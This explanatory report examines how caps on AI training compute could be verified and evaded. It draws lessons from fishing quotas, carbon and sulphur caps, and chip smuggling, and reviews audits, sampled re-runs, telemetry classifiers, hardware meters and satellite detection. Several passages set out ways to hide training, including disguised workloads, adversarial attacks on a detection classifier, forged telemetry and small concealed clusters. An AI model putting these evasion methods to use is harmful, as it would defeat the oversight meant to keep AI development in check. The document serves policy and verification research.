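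Hidden catches were equal to 37% of reported catches off West Africa and 3% in the north-east Pacific. Agnew and colleagues found that differences in the quality of government could explain about 40% of the variation in hidden catches between countries, while the price of fish had no significant effect. This suggests that weak enforcement matters at least as much as high profits. It is still consistent with the economics of cheating, because the price of fish is different from the price of permission to catch it.

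The newest global estimate is lower than the 2009 one. Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila (2026), in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, put the illicit trade at 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2019, or 8 to 15% of the marine catch. They took a reconstruction of unreported catches and assumed that a certain share entered illegal trade, so the difference may partly reflect the method. They think trade restrictions may have reduced illegal fishing, but also that fishers may simply have become better at passing off illegal fish as legal. Macfadyen (2023), in *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing*, discusses a review that found that 44 earlier studies defined illegal fishing inconsistently and often gave no range of error. National and regional figures cannot simply be added up, because they use different methods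 and sometimes cover the same waters.

Fines for illegal fishing are usually too low to deter it. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that, with a 20% chance of detection, fines would have to be 24 times higher to make it unprofitable. With a more realistic chance of 5 to 10%, they would have to be 74 to 173 times higher. In the Southern Ocean in the late 1990s, operators fishing illegally for the valuable Patagonian toothfish abandoned their ships when patrols caught them and bought new ones. Joint action by governments later reduced the illegal catch there from 33,700 tonnes in 1996/97 to 3,600 in 2006/07.

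The quota on Barents Sea cod, which Norway and Russia manage together, is a clear example of a limit that was circumvented. Most of the illegal catch came from licensed vessels, mainly Russian, that caught more than their share (Stokke 2009, *Trade Measures and the Combat of IUU Fishing*). In Soviet times, officials could compare a ship's reports with its deliveries to processing plants at home. This check stopped working after the Soviet economy opened up and crews sold their fish abroad or transferred it to cargo ships at sea.

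The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, estimated overfishing from ships' satellite tracks and hold sizes. Russian officials thought its figures were too high, and their own auditors estimated much less overfishing. The table combines figures from Stokke, FishSec's *Green light for Barents cod* (2009), BarentsObserver's *Overfishing down 84 percent* and the Norwegian Ministry of Fisheries and Coastal Affairs' *Winning the war on illegal fishing in the Barents Sea* (2013).

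| Year | ICES (tonnes) | Norwegian government (tonnes) | Russian auditors (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 90,000 | about 100,000 | – |
| 2005 | 166,000 | about 100,000 | about 39,000 |
| 2006 | – | 80,000, revised from 117,000 | – |
| 2007 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 2008 | – | 15,000 | – |
| 2009–2012 | – | none detected | – |

From 2007, countries around the north-east Atlantic had to refuse landings of frozen fish unless the ship's home government confirmed that the ship had enough quota and that its satellite track matched its reports. The Norwegian ministry considers these port checks a major reason for the improvement. The limit may also have become easier to comply with. Stokke notes that high quotas helped to keep cheating low in the late 1990s, and by 2009 the stock was recovering again.

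Icelandic trawlers had also been fishing for this cod in a patch of international waters where the quota did not bind them. Catches by outsiders like these reached about 50,000 tonnes in 1994, around 7% of the total. Norway closed its ports to fish caught this way and blacklisted the ships, but the Icelanders could land their catch at home. Iceland accepted the rules in 1999, after several years of poor catches, in return for a small share of the quota. Stokke thinks the share and the poor catches influenced Iceland more than the blacklist did.

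### Carbon dioxide

A company can legally escape a carbon price by having its steel made abroad. Using less fuel in one region also lowers the world price of coal and oil, so people elsewhere burn more. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies and found that leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home, typically ranged from 5 to 25%, with a mean of 14%. A charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods reduced the mean to 6%. These figures come from economic models and depend on assumptions such as how easily buyers switch to foreign steel.

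*Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade data and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had moved production abroad. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022), which tracked companies' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014, reached the same conclusion. But permits were cheap for most of that time and heavy industry received many of them free, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a tight cap.

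The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emissions targets only for industrial countries. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimates that, as a result, countries with targets increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without them by about 8%. The EU began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods in January 2026, but it is too early to judge the effect.

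### Sulphur dioxide

The American programme against acid rain had almost no evasion. A 1990 law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level, and phased in the limit from 1995. Owners received tradable allowances, each covering one ton. They had to measure the gas continuously with instruments in their chimneys and send hourly readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. An owner without enough allowances paid $2,000 for every excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost the same number of allowances from the following year. The agency did not have to prove intent or argue about the size of the fine.

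Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report nearly complete compliance. Sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Allowances mostly cost less than $200 in the 1990s. At that price, a $2,000 fine deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 10%. Because every chimney had monitoring instruments, the chance was close to 100%.

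This success had other causes besides monitoring. Deregulation of the railways had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, so complying cost much less than expected and owners had little to gain by cheating. Until 2000 the cap also covered only the largest and dirtiest plants, and the law required owners who shifted production to other plants to bring those plants into the programme or surrender allowances.

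### How training compute compares

These studies are not about AI, so applying them to training compute requires inference. The caps that leaked least had one or more of these features: few producers, measurement at the source, automatic penalties and trade restrictions on outsiders.

CFCs came from a limited number of chemical plants, so governments could eventually cut off most of the supply. Even fewer companies make advanced AI chips, and a secret chip factory would be harder to build than a secret CFC-11 workshop. But HFCs also come from a limited number of plants, and smuggling was widespread because nobody tracked the gas after it entered the EU. Governments would have to track chips after their sale too. Chips also last for years, unlike the gas in a leaking air conditioner, so one large smuggled shipment could supply several training runs.

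Training compute is harder to meter than sulphur, which a monitor can measure in a fixed chimney. A meter in a data centre could record how hard the chips are working but could not easily distinguish training from inference. The port checks on cod may be a better model, because inspectors compared a ship's declarations with records that its crew did not control. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's reported FLOP with the records of the company that rents out the chips. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres, which is in the same position as a Russian trawler that sold its catch abroad. Unlike CFC-11 production, a hidden training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, though a large one uses a lot of electricity.

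The automatic sulphur fine worked because owners could hardly dispute the readings. Developers could dispute a FLOP total, since it depends on what counts as training and on the numerical precision used. An automatic fine on compute would need an agreed counting method and a reliable meter.

**Trade restrictions.** Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could not buy the gases from members, and captains who caught cod illegally needed a port to land it. The AI equivalent would be to refuse chips to countries outside an agreement, which could work while they cannot make their own. Keeping out their models would be much harder, because developers can offer them over the internet without passing through customs. The Icelandic case suggests another approach, offering outsiders a share of the quota, but each share would also allow more legal training.

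Trained models also differ from all these goods because people can copy them. A smuggled tonne of refrigerant fills a limited number of air conditioners, so supplying more customers takes more smuggling. The developer of an unlicensed model can sell or publish the same file repeatedly without any more training. If 5% of cod is caught illegally, that catch supplies only 5% of the market, but a single unlicensed training run could supply every user who has the hardware to run the model.

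## Undeclared training runs on registered chips

A developer that wants to train a model in secret can most easily use the chips it already holds legally. It could serve customers on most of a data centre, train the model on the rest, and declare all of it as customer service. To detect this, a regulator would need some form of verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify how training compute is used and tested a few of them.

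### Telling one use from another

A large AI company uses its chips for inference, research experiments, small training runs that a rule would allow, and large runs that the rule might prohibit. A regulator can usually tell training from inference by the amount of computing, since training takes about three times as much per token.

That difference does not help with the other distinctions, because experiments and permitted small runs are also training. A hundred small runs and one large run may keep the same number of chips equally busy. To tell them apart, a regulator has to know which chips are working on the same model, and for how long.

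Some inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many practice questions, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Developers also use one model to write training data for another. A regulator that counts only the adjustments misses much of the compute behind the finished model, but counting all inference would include the compute used to serve the company's customers. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that contributes directly to parameter updates in a released model, with a list of specific exceptions.

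A developer can therefore declare the wrong total by mistake. It may misunderstand how to count the compute for a model made by merging two others, or treat an update as a new model when the regulator would add the compute to the old one's total. It may also misstate the total on purpose and blame the same ambiguities. An auditor who finds a discrepancy has to work out whether it was deliberate.

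### Accounting for every chip-hour

In their chapter on verification, Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared total from checking that no run has gone undeclared. One way to check a declared total is to see whether the two standard estimates agree. Suppose a developer declares a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1-405B, on H100s that reached 40% of their top 16-bit speed. The run should have taken about 27 million chip-hours. If the data centre's records show 40 million, either the chips ran at only 27% of top speed or they did something else for 13 million chip-hours. At 40% speed, that would be enough for another 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold.

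Checking a developer's declarations does not help with a run that the developer never declares. Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator could also add up the hours that a company's chips were available and ask the company to explain how each was used. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that any audit must establish both that the compute auditors can see matches the company's claims and that there is no compute they cannot see. Undeclared chips fall under the second requirement and need other methods.

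Small gaps in a company's records of chip use can hide large training runs. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions for the H100, a company with 100,000 of them could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If it failed to account for 1% of its chip-hours, the missing compute would be about three times the EU threshold. Some gaps have innocent causes, because companies keep spare chips, repair broken ones and wait for new ones to be installed.

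Companies that rent out chips already hold many of the necessary records, though each company sees only its own customers. They log chip types, chip-hours, network use and power draw for billing and fraud detection, so Ansari rates these records as usable now. Providers could also warn the authorities when a customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

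### Re-running samples of the declared work

An auditor who doubts the records can repeat some of the training. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters they were working on, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Auditors would later choose some chips, read the fingerprints and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see whether they produced the same parameters.

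The advantage of sampling is that inspectors have to repeat very little. If a hidden run takes up a share h of all chip time, and inspectors examine n random slices of that time, the chance that at least one slice comes from the hidden run is 1 − (1 − h)^n. For the company with 100,000 H100s, a 95% chance over a year would require these samples:

| Size of hidden run | Share of the year's compute | Random samples needed |
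|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.2% | 93 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.32% | 935 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.032% | 9,360 |

Even 9,360 one-hour samples would be a tiny part of the company's 876 million chip-hours. This estimate assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they draw and never mistake an honest record for a false one. The second assumption is weaker, because the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips. If 1% of honest records failed to reproduce, inspectors looking for the 10^24 run would get about 94 false alarms and about three real detections.

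Governments that distrust each other might treat one of those false alarms as proof of cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing a system first to learn what its typical false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which would continue until they could attribute the alarm to a technical error or malice.

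Inspectors also need the developer's model and data to repeat its work, and companies don't want to hand those over. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design that would place taps on the network cables to record what enters and leaves the servers. A separate group of computers, under physical guard, would then repeat the recorded work and release only a report in a format agreed beforehand. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* roughly guesses that this sort of measure would take one year to put in place.

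Cryptography might eventually replace some of the repetition. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that produces a mathematical proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. A regulator could use such proofs to confirm that chips declared as serving customers were doing so. Anyone can check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens in about 17 seconds, but producing it takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating the reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would increase a company's inference computing by about 7%, and proving one in a hundred would increase it by about 72%. The program covers only inference, and a proof about one reply does not show what the chips did the rest of the time.

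### Recognising training from outside

Chips behave differently when training a model than when answering questions, so a monitor may be able to recognise training without seeing any code. Ansari reported in April 2026 that software had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in records from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. However, the supercomputer's users were not trying to hide anything, and nobody had systematically tested the method on people who were.

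Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran that test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and how much memory is in use. None of the readings reveals the model or its data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. An earlier method that relied on a detailed profiling tool made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

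Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent Nvidia data centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. They then trained a classifier made up of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether each recording shows training.

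The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training, measured how well they worked and retrained the classifier on them. The classifier always recognised a disguise it had already seen.

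A real evader would try something new, so the more important test left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data each time. On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of the training hidden by an unfamiliar method, though the rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and up to 94% of the hidden training escaped detection. After retraining, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of unseen attacks of this kind.

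Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a lasting advantage because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An evader can slow the training down or mix it with other work, but still has to use the energy. They argue that either method would cost too much at the scale of the largest models. But they tested at most eight chips at a time, and their runs averaged less than three minutes. The largest developers train on thousands of chips for months, and nobody has published a similar test at that scale.

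False alarms hide small runs more easily than large ones. If 100,000 chips were all serving customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment, assuming the same error rate. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would need nearly 12,000 chips and would raise the number flagged to about 14,600, which inspectors would almost certainly notice. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would need fewer than 120 chips and would be hard to notice in the total. To find it, inspectors would have to look for chips that were flagged day after day.

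A developer that trains models legally has a simpler way to hide an undeclared run, which is to mix it in with declared ones, because the classifier detects only whether a chip is training. Inspectors would have to add up the training hours it finds and compare them with the company's declared runs. The classifier is more useful to a cloud provider whose customer claims not to be training, and to inspectors at a site registered for inference. It could also help expose a run split between several cloud providers, if each can recognise training on its own chips.

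Power meters for whole buildings are cruder. According to Ansari, a meter can show that a large group of chips is running, but it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives a false alarm rate. A meter is better at checking whether chips a company calls idle really are.

### Meters in the chips and people in the building

All these methods depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a company running its own data centre could return forged values unless the hardware prevents it. They list three safeguards: readings that nobody can alter on the chip, a hardware signature that protects them on the way to the inspector, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

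Chip makers could also build in a meter that counts FLOP. The H100 already contains counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A second design scatters about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. A third design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. This would be easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat the whole system.

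*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could also support private but verifiable reports on the data and training methods a developer used. Such reports would help with distinctions that cannot be made from a FLOP count.

No working prototype of a governance meter existed when Ansari reviewed the field. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get the meters into enough chips. If chip makers had started in early 2026, they would have reached that point between 2031 and 2034. He argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

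Until then, a regulator would depend heavily on people. Many employees know about a large training run and any of them might report it, which is why Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection. The closest thing to an inspection so far was when Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. METR was studying the speed of research, whereas an inspector looking for a hidden run would need access that the company could not limit.

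*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for inference.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on better models

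Some of the same methods appear in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a different kind of limit, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making its AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In the paper's example, the share used for improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20% under the limit, and the share used for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

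The cap covers training runs, experiments with new methods, the production of training data and any inference that supports this work. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that AI systems would start rapidly improving their own successors a year later under a 15% cap from January 2027. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

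To make the cap enforceable, each company would log all its work in a database. Every entry would include the type of chip, the hours it ran and who or what started the job. For research, the company would also record the code and data, and for inference, it would record the model and the number of tokens. The company would note whether customers' conversations later became training data and would keep transcripts unless a customer's contract forbade it. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

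This sorting is difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but this would leave no compute for safety research or customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler option, a temporary pause during which companies could have to spend all their compute on inference. Auditors would then mostly need to tell training from inference, which the classifier experiments suggest is feasible.

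Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company would regularly publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time, but readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

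An independent auditor would check all this, and the company would face legal consequences for false figures. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial reports, where misstatements could carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to then check the numbers more carefully themselves.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would create strong pressure to get around it. Executives might deceive the auditor, and employees might conceal work from the executives. Even without an outright lie, the figures could become misleading as staff learned to describe research in ways that kept it outside the cap, or to move it to computers the company did not count. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

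They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to evade the cap. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a 15% cap could allow 21% in practice. That would still be far below the 66% in their example, so the cap would slow research considerably.

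It would be much less reliable against a single secret run. For the company with 100,000 H100s, 6% of a year's compute is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and about 190 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly expects that checking only totals, such as a model's FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be sufficient. A regulator worried about one dangerous model would also have to inspect individual jobs, for instance by re-running samples of them.

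## Training on chips outside the registry

Inspectors can re-run samples of a company's work only if it was done on chips they know about. A developer with enough chips at an undeclared site would avoid the logs, audits and classifiers. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, it would have to obtain nearly 12,000 H100s without leaving a record, then keep the large building that houses them secret.

### Where the chips could come from

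*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several sources of unregistered chips. Smuggled chips have few formal records, so investigators cannot trace them through invoices and customs papers. A government that expects a worldwide ban may buy chips in advance and withhold some from the registry. Armed forces may hold chips at secret sites and refuse to admit foreign inspectors. A state may also stay out of the agreement.

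In March 2025, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of Nvidia chips in a single day, probably because the United States was about to tighten its export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Chips bought early stay useful for years. Servers with Nvidia's A100, which is more than five years old, have tripled in price and cost up to $82,000.

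Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes about 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which Chinese military units tried to buy Nvidia products. The quantities were often as small as one eight-chip server, and not every attempt succeeded. Secret military sites are a problem even if nothing forbidden happens in them, because a state that keeps inspectors out cannot prove to its rivals that it is following the rules.

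A developer can train on chips in a state outside an agreement without moving any hardware there. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, because American controls have limited where chips may go but not who may use them. A White House adviser said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such remote access. A state outside a training agreement could rent out chips in the same way, and inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres. Barnett thinks that diplomatic pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few such states, but that enough untracked hardware in them could make the restriction unworkable.

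### Three tasks for inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from violating the rule, keeping newly made chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and finds that most of the attention goes to the first task.

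They expect the first two tasks to remain possible even if the limit falls a lot. For monitored chips, inspectors could use the methods in the previous section. If those left any doubt, inspectors could cut the power to the building and check that it stayed off. This would work as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, although a lower limit would mean monitoring more facilities at a higher cost.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the small number of suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre or, in the worst case, halt production. A very low compute limit would make a secret factory more feasible, because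 simpler chips would be enough to exceed it. But that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Finding hidden chips is harder because inspectors do not know how many there are or where to look. If inspectors fully control new production, they have to search only once, when the agreement starts. But with a lower compute limit, a smaller facility can break the rule, and smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

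### How small a facility can be before it disappears

The table combines their analysis with training times calculated from Scher and colleagues' assumptions about the H100. One H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt of power, including its supporting equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
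|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, rare on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |

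Satellites can reliably find the largest unregistered data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far bigger building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small site stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

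Satellite detection is almost enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP. To exceed that limit within four months, a developer would need a site that satellites can see, unless it linked several smaller sites, which would make training somewhat less efficient. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a developer could exceed it in the same time with 1,000 chips at a site that looks like a small hospital from above. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 100 chips would be enough, and they fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

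Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 MW is visible to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners use power in much the same way. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW is one of millions of mid-sized customers. The power company also has to cooperate, and its records do not cover a site that generates its own electricity.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. However, detection may also work below 10 MW. That figure comes from one analysis of public images that included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

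### What an unaccounted chip means

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and identified the facilities that house 15% of the total. It looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. Most of those are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued.

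Of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced.

That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over a day, but they would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be almost impossible to hide. The chips may instead be spread across thousands of small firms that each own a few hundred, too few to train a very large model, so a missing chip is not evidence of a secret run. But just over 1% of the million would be enough for the 100-day run.

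The count is also uncertain by about as many chips as are missing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to an error that had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Any such count soon goes out of date, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

Even when a company is known to own chips, it may not disclose where they are, and it may rent them to somebody else.

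### Chip smuggling into China

The closest existing case of leakage is the smuggling of AI chips into China. Like limits on training, export controls depend on knowing where chips are after they are sold, and Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to check this.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

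Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The figure combines two separate estimates, a median of 530,000 based on evidence about chips that left legitimate supply chains and a median of 700,000 based on evidence about sellers inside China.

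The first estimate starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. It assumed about a quarter but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimate.

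Other evidence does not narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. That would exceed Epoch AI's upper bound, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026. The chip count would also be lower if the gigawatt figure includes servers and cooling. Nvidia calls the trade insignificant and says that recent court cases involved less than half a percent of controlled products, but those cases cover only what prosecutors have found.

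Evasion seems to have been fairly cheap. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that mark-up, the chips for the 100-day run would cost about $550 million to $730 million instead of $365 million, and a well-funded company or a government could afford the difference. Smuggling also rose when the rules tightened, as the economics of quotas would predict. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the following three months or so.

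Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have brought several large cases. The table draws on Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* and the Tom's Hardware article on SemiAnalysis's estimate. The amounts are alleged, and a Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

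| Charges | Accused | Alleged shipments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, United States | Four people who used a front company | Hundreds of Nvidia chips, from 2023 |
| March 2026, United States | Three people linked to Supermicro | At least $510 million of servers in April and May 2025, out of $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary |
| August 2026, Taiwan | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 reached China |
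| October 2026, United States | The owner of Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers, mostly in 2023 and 2024 |

The Supermicro indictment came ten months after the alleged deliveries, and the gap in the Earthmade case was about two years. These cases may deter other smugglers, and catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier deliveries. But a developer that received chips in May 2025 could have finished a 100-day training run well before anyone was charged.

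### Tracking chips from the factory

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production tracking. Chip makers would have to record every AI chip, and governments would check that each one arrived at a monitored site. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold, because so few factories make AI chips.

The manufacturers also have to know who their real customers are. Manufacturing is the easiest part of the supply chain to watch, but parts have still been diverted from it on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports on a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, states that Huawei obtained millions of parts for AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company. A US rule from early 2025 requires manufacturers to check their customers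 more carefully, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Moolenaar says that manufacturers have generally complied anyway.

A registry would keep an up-to-date record of each chip's owner and location after its sale. For chips already sold, it would depend on sellers' records and owners' declarations, and smugglers would not declare theirs. Inspectors could still treat possession of an unlisted old chip as a violation, without having to prove what the chip had computed.

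### Checking where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a trusted server nearby sends it a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

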